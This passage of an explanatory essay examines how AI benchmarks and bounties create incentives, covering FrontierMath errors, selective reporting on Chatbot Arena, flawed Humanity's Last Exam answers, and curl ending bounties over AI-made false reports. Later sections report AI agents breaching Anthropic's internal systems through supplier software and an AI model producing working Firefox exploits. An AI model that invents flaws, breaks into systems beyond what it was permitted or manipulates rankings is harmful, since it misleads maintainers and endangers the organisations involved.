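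Secrecy also hid a lot of mistakes. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. After an audit in 2026, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all the models' scores rose, though their ranking stayed similar. Faults in the test had therefore been lowering models' scores for about a year and a half.

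Epoch found a fault of this kind in one of the few problems it had published. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but Epoch had meant to ask a different one. Because the problem was public, any mathematician could have spotted the fault. For most of the private problems, OpenAI was the only AI company that could compare its models' answers with the official solutions, so it was the only one with a chance to learn which of its models' apparent failures were Epoch's mistakes.

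### Tests without an answer key

The corrected version of Tier 4 remained difficult for only about three months. When Epoch released it in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 88%, even though OpenAI was the only lab with access to any of the solutions. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which is what a model would get by solving 40 of the tier's 41 private problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%.

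OpenAI's access to the problems can't explain that score, unless Epoch has since handed over the 20 Tier 4 problems it was withholding before the audit. Epoch then removed seven problems from the tier. Even if all seven came from the withheld group, 13 would remain, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of those.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses next to the scores that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Funders* commits Epoch to disclosing all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and lists the 2026 audit among its work for OpenAI. So a company with a stake in the scores also sponsored the correction of the test. This is a conflict of interest, but readers can now take it into account. Epoch has also disclosed that xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4, and said it signed no nondisclosure agreement and publishes all results.

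Epoch AI's newer tests use problems that nobody has solved, so nobody holds the answers. Epoch collected 14 such problems for *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, with a grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences, and wrote programs that can check a proposed solution. It charges for the use of these programs and has promised to sell access to everyone on the same terms. The funders page lists OpenAI as a client for this too.

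Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a fully public test of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to produce a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. Each model gets one attempt per problem and a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the four other models solved none. The format puts models at a disadvantage, because a proof that fits in a short paper can become enormous in Lean. One 18-page proof of a different Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines.

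Contamination will eventually affect this test as well, because people publish solutions. Epoch AI now lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved, some of them perhaps without help from AI. It plans to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ends. That works for published solutions, but a lab that privately proves one of the theorems could train its next model on the proof, and Epoch would have no way to know. Companies that buy access to the Open Problems programs must tell Epoch when they succeed, but a lab with an Erdős proof can check it in Lean on its own computers without telling anyone.

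## Chatbot Arena and the scores that were never published

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any request, two anonymous AI models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, so there is no answer key to leak. Visitors had cast 3.5 million votes by September 2025, according to Contrary Research.

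Arena turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that some sports also use. It gives each AI model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$, and the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

Arena calculates the model strengths that best fit all the votes, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. It then converts the strengths to a scale like chess ratings, on which a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time and one with a 20-point lead about 53%. On 24 November 2026 the top three text models, all from Google, were within 16 points of each other, at 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026).

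A high rank on Chatbot Arena is good publicity. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) describe Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion* as the standard way to compare AI models, with enormous influence on the press and the industry. Labs will spend a lot to get a good score. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues cite an estimate in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on another test, ARC-AGI.

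Bettors care about the ranking too, because prediction markets on the best AI model settle by it. Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms, a contract on a model pays out if that model is top at 10 a.m. Eastern time on the chosen date. Polymarket's monthly contract is on the company rather than the model and settles at noon, so the two sites can disagree if the lead changes in between. If two companies remain tied on Polymarket after every other comparison, the one that comes first in the alphabet wins. DeFi Rate puts trading in the Polymarket contract at $36.3 million in December 2025, falling to $4.2 million by October 2026. Raab (2025) reported that a day trader made $10,000 in a few hours by betting against GPT-5 after noticing that others were misreading a ranking site.

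Arena's staff therefore run a ranking that is used to settle bets, and labs that test models there in private learn the results before traders do. At least one contract settled by the ranking bars both groups from trading, according to Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?*. Voters could also change the result. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes an offline simulation in which an attacker altered the ranking with roughly a thousand votes. The attack assumes that the site has no bot protection or similar defences, but Arena has some.

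### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download. One of them, Maverick, reached second place on Arena. But according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, visitors had voted on a version "optimized for conversationality", not the one that people could download.

Arena responded within days, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. It said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the ranked model was customised. Arena published more than 2,000 of the variant's contests, added the downloadable version to the ranking and promised to update its policies. Meta had not completely hidden the difference, since the ranked model's name ended in "Experimental", but readers could not tell from that word that the model in second place was not the one they would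 get.

The score fairly measured a model that the public couldn't download, but readers naturally assumed it was for the model available to them. This misled people without anyone needing to fake a vote.

### Twenty-seven private tests

Meta had also tested many other versions. Later that month, Singh and colleagues published an audit of Arena based on about two million contests between 243 models from 42 developers. They accused Arena of permitting *selective reporting*, which means running many tests and publishing only the favourable results.

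Arena leaves private models out of the data it releases, so Singh and colleagues had to collect examples themselves. They recorded about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who made them. If a model consistently named the same company, they counted it as that company's. They found 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, and ten from Google. Another 16 from Meta were on Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. They found none from universities.

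These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify who made them. The study period also included the run-up to Llama 4, when Meta was bound to be testing more than usual. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a lab whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests.

The researchers could see that the private variants existed, but not how they had scored, so "The Leaderboard Illusion" shows that Meta could have picked its luckiest result, not that it did. To find out how much such a choice might raise a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also tried two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097,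 with nine models in between.

### How much luck adds

Suppose a lab has 27 equally good variants, each with a true score of 1,400. Arena estimates scores from a limited number of votes, so each estimate has a random error, say with a standard deviation of 10 points. That is realistic for 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires to list a model. With that many votes between evenly matched models, the error in the share of wins is about 1.6 percentage points, and each percentage point is worth about seven points on Arena's scale.

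Any one variant has only a 2.3% chance of scoring 1,420 or more. But the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

$$1 - 0.9772^{27} \approx 0.46.$$

On average, the highest of 27 such scores is two standard deviations above the true value. The lab can therefore expect its highest-scoring variant to score about 1,420, even though it is no better than the rest. The table shows the expected exaggeration for other numbers of variants, and for estimates with half the error, which require four times as many votes.

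| Equally good variants tested | Exaggeration with a 10-point error | Exaggeration with a 5-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the table's figure for an error of 5 points.

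Singh and colleagues give much larger figures from a simulation, but the figures are inconsistent. In one place, testing 10 variants adds about 100 points to the best score, and in another, testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena fairly objected that these figures depend on how much variation the researchers put into the simulation. For the best of 10 to score 100 points above the average, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. Random error of 10 points can't produce that much spread, so nearly all of the gain would come from real differences between the variants.

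LMArena also objected that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That's true, but a lab that can choose between two scores benefits from this kind of error.

In practice, variants usually differ in quality, and helping a lab find its best one is a useful service, as LMArena argued. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the measurement error. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 14, and the best of 27 will score about 28 points above the average. About half of that lead is luck, so the lab has chosen a better model but advertises a score about 14 points too high.

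### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose one lab publishes a score of 1,420 and a rival publishes 1,410, both with a 10-point error. If each tested a single model, the first lab's model has about a three in four chance of being better. If the first lab instead picked the best of 27 equally good variants, its true score is probably nearer 1,400, and the rival's model is probably better. The published scores are the same either way, so a reader who doesn't know how many variants were tested can't tell which lab is ahead. The published margin of error doesn't account for this selection because it describes a single measurement.

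A reader who knows how many variants were tested can roughly correct for the selection of the best score. Publishing every score would be better still, because the correction also depends on how much the variants really differ. If 26 scores cluster around 1,400 and one is 1,420, the reader can guess that the top score was partly luck.

Arena's readers faced the case that Milgrom left open, in which the buyer doesn't know how many facts the salesman has. But Arena knows how many variants each lab has tested and could easily confirm the number. *LMArena's Celebrating Community Impact* mentions more than 300 pre-release tests, so Arena evidently keeps count. If Arena offered to certify the number, labs would have the same reason to disclose it as Grossman's apple sellers, and readers could reasonably suspect any lab that stayed silent.

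### What Arena changed

LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large labs tested more because they built more. It had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, including those that handle images.

LMArena also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and Willison (2024) quoted part of it that April. The passage allows developers to test unreleased models anonymously. It doesn't cover testing many versions of one model, which LMArena promised in its reply to address explicitly in a future policy. A small lab could therefore have read the passage without realising it could enter 27 variants. Willison also complained that LMArena didn't address the unpublished scores in its first response to the study.

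LMArena's best argument was that the exaggeration fades as new people vote. If a model's first 1,000 votes overstate its score by 20 points, the expected exaggeration falls to 10 after 1,000 fresh votes and to 2 after 9,000. That helps someone who checks the ranking months later, but launch announcements use the early scores, and so does a bet that settles two days after a launch. Kalshi's terms make no exception for scores that Arena considers preliminary.

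In its reply, LMArena said it planned to mark a new model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the lab had tested more than ten models in parallel. A lab could have tested exactly ten models, gained about 15 points from luck and received no provisional mark. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) have no such threshold. If a lab tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has enough new votes.

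Arena also has a rule that would have applied to a model like the Llama 4 variant. A lab that wants a ranking shortly before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. A lab also cannot stop the test of a public model after seeing how the votes are going. Arena has also become more open about retiring old models and now keeps a public list of them. Singh and colleagues had found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models while officially listing only 47 as retired.

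For unreleased models, labs can still do most of what Singh and colleagues objected to. They can test several variants at once and withdraw any of them, and Arena sends them the results privately. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants a lab tried. A lab may still test 27 and release the one with the highest score, though the "preliminary" mark now stays on that score until fresh votes come in.

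Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. With a 10-point error, choosing the best of three would still add about 8 points to the score, so the limit would help less than publication. LMArena says it publishes scores only for publicly available models so that people can check the results themselves. This is a reasonable argument against publishing scores for models that nobody can use. Labs might add that rivals could learn about their progress from the scores of failed variants. Neither objection is a very persuasive reason to withhold the number of variants tested.

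### What the visitors' questions are worth

A lab that tests on Arena also learns what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the test data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models had together received 8.9%. LMArena objected that this comparison leaves out models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose training data and code may not be, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' own estimates give a similar total of 38.6%, since they attribute a further 29.7% to these other models.

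The questions are useful to a lab because some of them recur. Of the questions Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. To test how much a lab could gain from Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained a small model on three mixtures of data and compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, an older Meta model. The small model won 23.5% of the comparisons with no Arena data in its training, 42.7% with 30% Arena data, and 49.9% with 70%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the training had apparently made its answers more appealing to Arena's visitors without improving its general knowledge.

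LMArena pointed out that these comparisons used ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions with answers judged by an AI model, so they don't show how human voters would have reacted. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results closely track the human ranking across existing models, but that relationship might not hold for a model trained on the same kind of data as the test. Based on the experiment, access to the questions probably helps, but the size of the gain on Arena itself is uncertain.

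### A model of training for the test

A lab can train for the kinds of task in a test without seeing the questions. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game between an evaluator and a developer, each of whom knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. The evaluator announces how it will choose its tests, the developer trains a model, and then the evaluator tests it.

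For example, suppose society cares equally about coding, maths and medical advice, but the evaluator has tests only for coding and maths. If the evaluator announces both tests in advance, a developer that cares only about its score has no reason to work on medical advice. If the evaluator secretly picks one test at random, the developer has to guess which subject it will be tested on. A developer that thinks there may be a medical test will train for it, even though no such test exists. In this model, the evaluator can benefit when a developer overestimates how much the evaluator knows.

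Truong and colleagues prove that the result falls short of what is best for society by at most $4BD$. Here $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models on any one task, and $D$ is the distance between society's priorities and the developer's beliefs about the test, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. If the developer expects coding, maths and medicine with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, then $D$ is about 0.13 and the shortfall is at most $0.53B$. If the developer rules out a medical test, $D$ is a third and the limit rises to $1.33B$. That limit is uninformative, because a difference in average performance can never exceed $B$.

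A test with one random task also gives a noisy ranking. Using more tasks reduces the noise but reveals more about what the evaluator has. Truong and colleagues show that if a developer starts with beliefs that match society's priorities and then sees $k$ tasks in each of $t$ rounds, the shortfall is at most

$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt + N},$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks that exist. With 100 tasks and five revealed each month, the limit is $0.36B$ after two months, and by the seventh month it has passed $B$. This shows how the protection can wear off, but not that it must. An upper limit on the harm can rise while the harm itself stays small. Their remedy is for the evaluator to keep finding new kinds of task.

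The result about fixed tests is also narrower than it may sound. It proves that for any published test that misses some tasks, the developer's choice is not the best one for society under some possible set of tasks and priorities, but it doesn't prove that this happens with any particular benchmark. The developer in the model is rational and cares only about its expected score, whereas a real lab also has customers who will notice bad medical advice. Truong and colleagues tested their theory in a partly synthetic experiment built on exam questions, not on the behaviour of actual labs.

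Chatbot Arena looks a bit like the random test, because nobody knows what the next visitor will ask. But labs see the questions their models receive, and many visitors ask similar ones each month, so labs can learn what to expect.

### A model of influencing the test

A company can also try to change the test itself. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that companies will put more effort into this as the stakes rise. In their model a benchmark gives each question a weight, and a company can spend effort $\ell$ to increase the weight of questions that suit its product. It could do the same thing more quietly by persuading the benchmark's makers to include some topics and drop others. The company's payoff is

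$$R(s) - C(e_q, e_b) - \kappa(\ell),$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward for a score of $s$, $C$ is the cost of improving the product ($e_q$) and of preparing for the test ($e_b$), and $\kappa$ is the cost of influence. If each extra point on the benchmark is worth more, or if its makers are easier to sway, then each unit of effort earns more.

The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on costs that the model doesn't specify. Suppose $\ell$ units of effort to influence the test cost $c\ell^2$, and each unit brings in $r$. The company does best with $\ell = r/(2c)$, so doubling the stake $r$ doubles the effort. But a scandal over a rigged test may do more damage when the test is important. If $c$ doubles along with $r$, the effort stays the same. As with the decision to disclose a fact, the effort depends on the ratio of the cost to the stake.

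Esposito and Zhang also assume that a favourable change in the weights raises the company's score, but they don't include this step in their equation for the score. They leave out rivals who might be lobbying for the opposite change. Their data cover the earnings of more than 1,000 professionals who do training and evaluation work for AI developers, not what companies do to influence tests. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of Arena's problems grew out of a series of concessions to large labs, which would fit the model, but they have no measure of how hard any lab pushed for those concessions.

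## Bounties for exam questions and for software flaws

The makers of a test can create a stake by paying for questions. A *bounty* is a reward for anyone who supplies a specified finding, question or flaw, and it gives people a reason to reveal what they would otherwise keep to themselves. In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and Scale AI offered a bounty for exam questions that leading AI models couldn't answer. Models were scoring above 90% on older tests such as MMLU, and the organisers wanted a harder one, which they called Humanity's Last Exam.

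*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports a prize fund of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question got into the exam could also become a co-author of the paper, and some academics probably valued that more than $500.

The submission website first gave each question to several leading models. If a question had an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong for the question to pass. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. Human experts then reviewed those, and 2,500 entered the final public exam. The organisers did not expect reviewers to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

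### Why hard questions are often wrong

A model can fail a question because it is hard or because the answer key is wrong, and the website couldn't tell which. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 100 of them have a wrong key. Models fail 98% of those, because matching a wrong answer takes luck, but they fail only 20% of the 900 sound ones. The filter therefore accepts 98 wrong questions and 180 sound ones, so the share of accepted questions that are wrong is

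$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.98}{0.1 \times 0.98 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 35\%.$$

Economists call this *adverse selection*. An offer's terms attract a disproportionate share of bad cases, as when cheap health insurance attracts people who expect to be ill. Here the problem gets worse as models improve, because they solve more of the sound questions while the wrong ones still get through.

| Share of sound questions that models fail | Sound questions accepted | Wrong questions accepted | Share of accepted questions that are wrong |
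|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 98 | 18% |
| 20% | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| 5% | 45 | 98 | 69% |
| 1% | 9 | 98 | 92% |

Reviewers can undo some of this. If they reject 60% of the wrong questions in the second row and none of the sound ones, the share of wrong questions falls from 35% to 18%.

A looser filter also helps. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a maths test that accepts a question if at most three of five models solve it. The test's guidelines also rule out questions that models fail only because of a silly misunderstanding, such as taking a variable called π for the number. But a looser filter makes the test easier, so models will probably master it sooner.

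Nobody knows how many of the 70,000 attempts at Humanity's Last Exam had wrong answers, but it wouldn't have taken many to do damage. If 98% of the wrong ones got past the models, an error rate of just 3% among the attempts would have made about 16% of the 13,000 surviving questions wrong. (The attempts may include several versions of one question, since a contributor could keep rewording it until every model failed. Rewording is also a good way to introduce a mistake.)

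The payment gave contributors no reason to volunteer doubts. Suppose a chemist is 70% sure of her answer and learns that every model has disagreed with it. Her question has passed, but given the failure rates above, she should now be only 32% sure that she is right. She risks losing the money and the co-authorship if she tells the reviewer, who has five minutes to spare and probably won't notice the problem otherwise.

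The organisers could have held back part of each prize until a second expert had solved the question without seeing the answer key, much as Zhang and colleagues had people check their new arithmetic problems. Such a check is cheap for school arithmetic, but it might cost more than the $500 prize for a question that only a few specialists can answer.

### The audits and the makers' reply

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, noticed errors in the exam after testing its own agent on the biology and chemistry questions. It audited those questions using human experts and AI analysis. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse found published research directly contradicting the official answer for about 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the text-only questions in those subjects. FutureHouse blamed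 the way the organisers had rewarded questions that models failed.

One of the disputed questions asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each lasting about a millisecond. Chemists expect the element to be solid at room temperature, so it may not be a gas. A model that gave a sensible answer based on the gases in the atmosphere would have been marked wrong.

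Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, ran their own check and added the results to a later version of their paper. Experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, which Phan and colleagues consider closer to FutureHouse's approach.

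The counting rule can easily make that much difference. Suppose three experts check each question, and each wrongly objects to 5% of the sound ones. At least one will object to 14% of the sound questions, but a majority will object to fewer than 1%. But if each expert spots only 60% of the real mistakes, a majority will catch just 65%, while a single objection would catch 94%. So 25% may be too high and 18% too low. Both organisations also had an interest in the answer, because FutureHouse's agent had been losing marks on these questions and the makers' reputation depended on them.

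As with SWE-bench Verified, faulty questions limit how high a model can honestly score, and the limit is about 84.6% based on the makers' overall figure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% with tools for Fable 5.2, which would mean it solved about 88% of the sound questions.

The organisers later offered a second bounty, this time for finding errors in the exam. They also maintain a corrected version called HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the version of 17 September 2026, which followed a year of corrections by staff and outside experts. The organisers had also replaced some easy questions with harder ones they had held back.

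Swapping easy questions for hard ones can bring the selection problem back. If an exam of 2,500 questions has 375 wrong answers and models can solve 80% of the other questions, removing every question that models can solve would leave 800, and 47% of those would have wrong answers. Scale Labs mentions replacing only some of the easy questions, but the new ones need more checking than the ones they replace.

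The makers have since also issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). Cutting the exam from 2,500 questions to 1,000 raises the typical random error for a model at that level from about 0.9 points to about 1.5, which is a small loss if the refinement removed most of the wrong answers.

### Paying for silence about a flaw

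Software companies also offer bounties, for flaws that criminals could use to break into their products. Humanity's Last Exam paid experts to make what they knew public, whereas a company that pays for a flaw wants the finder to report it in full and keep it secret from everyone else, at least for a while.

The usual arrangement is *coordinated disclosure*. The finder reports the flaw privately, the company writes a fix and sends it to customers, and then the finder and the company publish the details. Publication lets customers see why they should update and lets other programmers learn from the mistake. The finder gets the credit, which someone looking for work may value more than the reward.

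Most finders set a deadline, after which they will publish whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. To see why, suppose a fix costs $50,000, and the company thinks there is a 2% chance that criminals will find the flaw this year, in which case it will lose $1 million. Its expected loss is $20,000, so a company that cares only about its own money won't fix the flaw, even if its customers would lose far more. But if the company knows that the finder will publish in 90 days, and that publication would make an attack on the unfixed product very likely, it will expect to lose less money by paying for the fix.

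Ninety days has been a common disclosure deadline since Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted it in 2014. But the right length depends on how long the flaw will stay secret. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and to 45 for the rest. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the new limits apply in 2027 and that Anthropic chose them because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

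Suppose that each day there is a 0.2% chance that someone else finds a software flaw. The chance that someone finds it is about 16% over 90 days and 6% over 30 days. If AI raises the daily chance to 2%, those figures become 84% and 45%. Keeping the flaw secret for three months would then mostly keep customers from learning about it.

If a company needs 60 days to write and test a fix, a 30-day deadline leaves its customers exposed for a month to anyone who reads the announcement. Volunteers who maintain free software in their evenings will find a 30-day deadline especially hard to meet.

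A recent example suggests, but doesn't show, that publicity speeds up repairs. The cybersecurity firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard introduced by Anthropic that lets AI assistants interact with other computer systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that developers had released fixes for the five flaws the firm had identified publicly, while many of those it had reported privately still had no fix. Publicity may have prompted the five fixes, but the same pattern would appear if the firm followed coordinated disclosure, in which a flaw is named only after its fix is out.

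### Other buyers and longer silences

A finder can also sell a flaw to someone who wants to use it. Brokers buy flaws and resell them, mainly to governments that use them for spying. In 2019 the broker Zerodium publicly offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without its owner clicking on anything. Few companies pay bounties that large, but a smaller bounty can be enough because many finders would refuse to sell to a broker or would worry about the law.

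The broker's customer also pays for silence, but wants it to last as long as possible, because a fix makes the purchase worthless. Faster rediscovery should therefore reduce what brokers will pay. If the chance that someone else finds a secret flaw rises from 0.2% to 2% a day, the average time until they find it falls from 500 days to 50. Faster rediscovery helps the public only if the next finder reports the flaw instead of selling it to another government.

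Some companies' bounty terms can keep a flaw secret for longer than a fix requires. They let a finder publish only with the company's consent and set no deadline for giving it. A finder who publishes anyway may lose the reward and the company's promise not to sue. In the example above, paying $5,000 for a report under such terms would cost the company much less than a $50,000 fix. Finders who want to publish can report the flaw outside the bounty programme, but then they give up the reward and often the legal protection.

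### Why curl stopped paying

curl is a free program for transferring data between computers, and a vast number of phones, cars and servers contain it. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the project would stop paying for reports on 31 January 2026, after nearly seven years. It was receiving too many worthless ones, many of them written by AI.

The bounty had worked well for a long time. Stenberg told The Stack, a technology news site, that it had uncovered about 87 confirmed flaws for just over $100,000, about $1,150 each. The project's page on HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lists 82 resolved reports but only $16,300 in payments, perhaps because some payments went through other channels.

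AI reduced the effort needed to make a claim. Suppose the reward is $1,000 and one careless AI-written report in 200 describes a real flaw. Each report then earns its sender $5 on average. Nobody would spend three hours writing a report for $5, but someone who can produce one every minute would expect to make $300 an hour. If each report takes an hour to check, curl's maintainers would spend 199 hours on false reports for every real flaw. These reporters could invent a flaw with almost no effort, unlike Grossman's apple seller, who could keep quiet but couldn't lie.

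LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes the less drastic remedies Stenberg tried first. He added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked better, but not well enough. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the final notice, in which the project blamed the bounty for "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The project still welcomes valid reports.

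A refundable deposit might have been another option. A $20 deposit, returned for any report made in good faith, would make a $5 gamble unattractive. But it would also put off students and people in poor countries, and somebody would have to judge whether each report was made in good faith.

A ban on AI would also have excluded good reports. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knows of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. Removing the money was a cruder way to sort reporters, since it kept those who wanted credit or a safer program and lost anyone who needed to be paid. Maintainers may also come to rely less on strangers. In May, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic was offering open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation to search their own code for flaws.

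curl had the same selection problem as Humanity's Last Exam, but it couldn't tell reviewers to give up after five minutes. Missing a real flaw in software that so many devices contain could be disastrous. So the exam ended up with wrong answers, and curl ended up with exhausted maintainers.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's internal systems while taking part in the company's bounty programme. The two companies agree on most of what happened. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) draws on a draft of Cathedral's report that The Washington Post reviewed. The agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in business software from other suppliers. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

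Anthropic confirmed the intrusion and said it was limited to parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. The researchers did not reach source code, customers' conversations with Claude, or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic added that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both timings can be right if the 12 hours began when the agents turned to the other suppliers' products.

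The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives a fuller account in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix.

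Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about the intrusion's significance and Cathedral's conduct. Cathedral's draft presents the intrusion as a warning to every American company, because weaknesses in ordinary office software were enough to get inside one of the most advanced. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the bounty's rules and had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral maintained that it had accessed as little data as possible, as good practice requires.

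Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found a serious problem, outside software is a risk for every company, and Anthropic could have managed it better. His view supports Cathedral on the importance of the finding, but it doesn't settle whether Cathedral broke the rules.

The rule about disclosing all activity matters because, after an intrusion, a company has to work out which traces in its records came from the invited tester and which might have come from a criminal. If the tester leaves something out, the company may waste days investigating it or wrongly assume it was harmless. A company can invite hackers to test its own systems, but it can't give permission on behalf of its software suppliers. Cathedral notified those suppliers and kept their names out of the report.

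Both companies had far more at stake than a bounty payment. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government and business, investors valued it at $1.4 billion, and three federal agencies had recently hired it. Breaking into a leading AI lab was excellent advertising, worth far more to Cathedral than a reward for staying quiet. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which it did on 19 November, so it had good reason to want the intrusion to look small. Neither company's description of the intrusion's importance is very reliable without the evidence.

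The evidence about the rules is mostly private. Anyone could read the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so FutureHouse could check them against published research and quantify the mistakes. Judging whether Cathedral disclosed everything would require comparing its agents' logs with Anthropic's records, and neither company is likely to publish those. A security bounty could name an independent examiner in advance, with the right to see both sides' records if the finder and the company disagree.

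## Warning the public about a dangerous capability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview, its unreleased AI model, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, the company gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It offered up to $100 million of free use.

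A bounty hunter usually reports a flaw to one company, but Anthropic was telling everybody at once. Defenders learned that they should hurry, and rival labs learned in some detail how far Anthropic had got. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that Anthropic's previous best model had turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. They added that they hadn't specifically trained the model to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. That could encourage a rival, since it meant that no secret technique was necessary.

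### The charge of fear-based marketing

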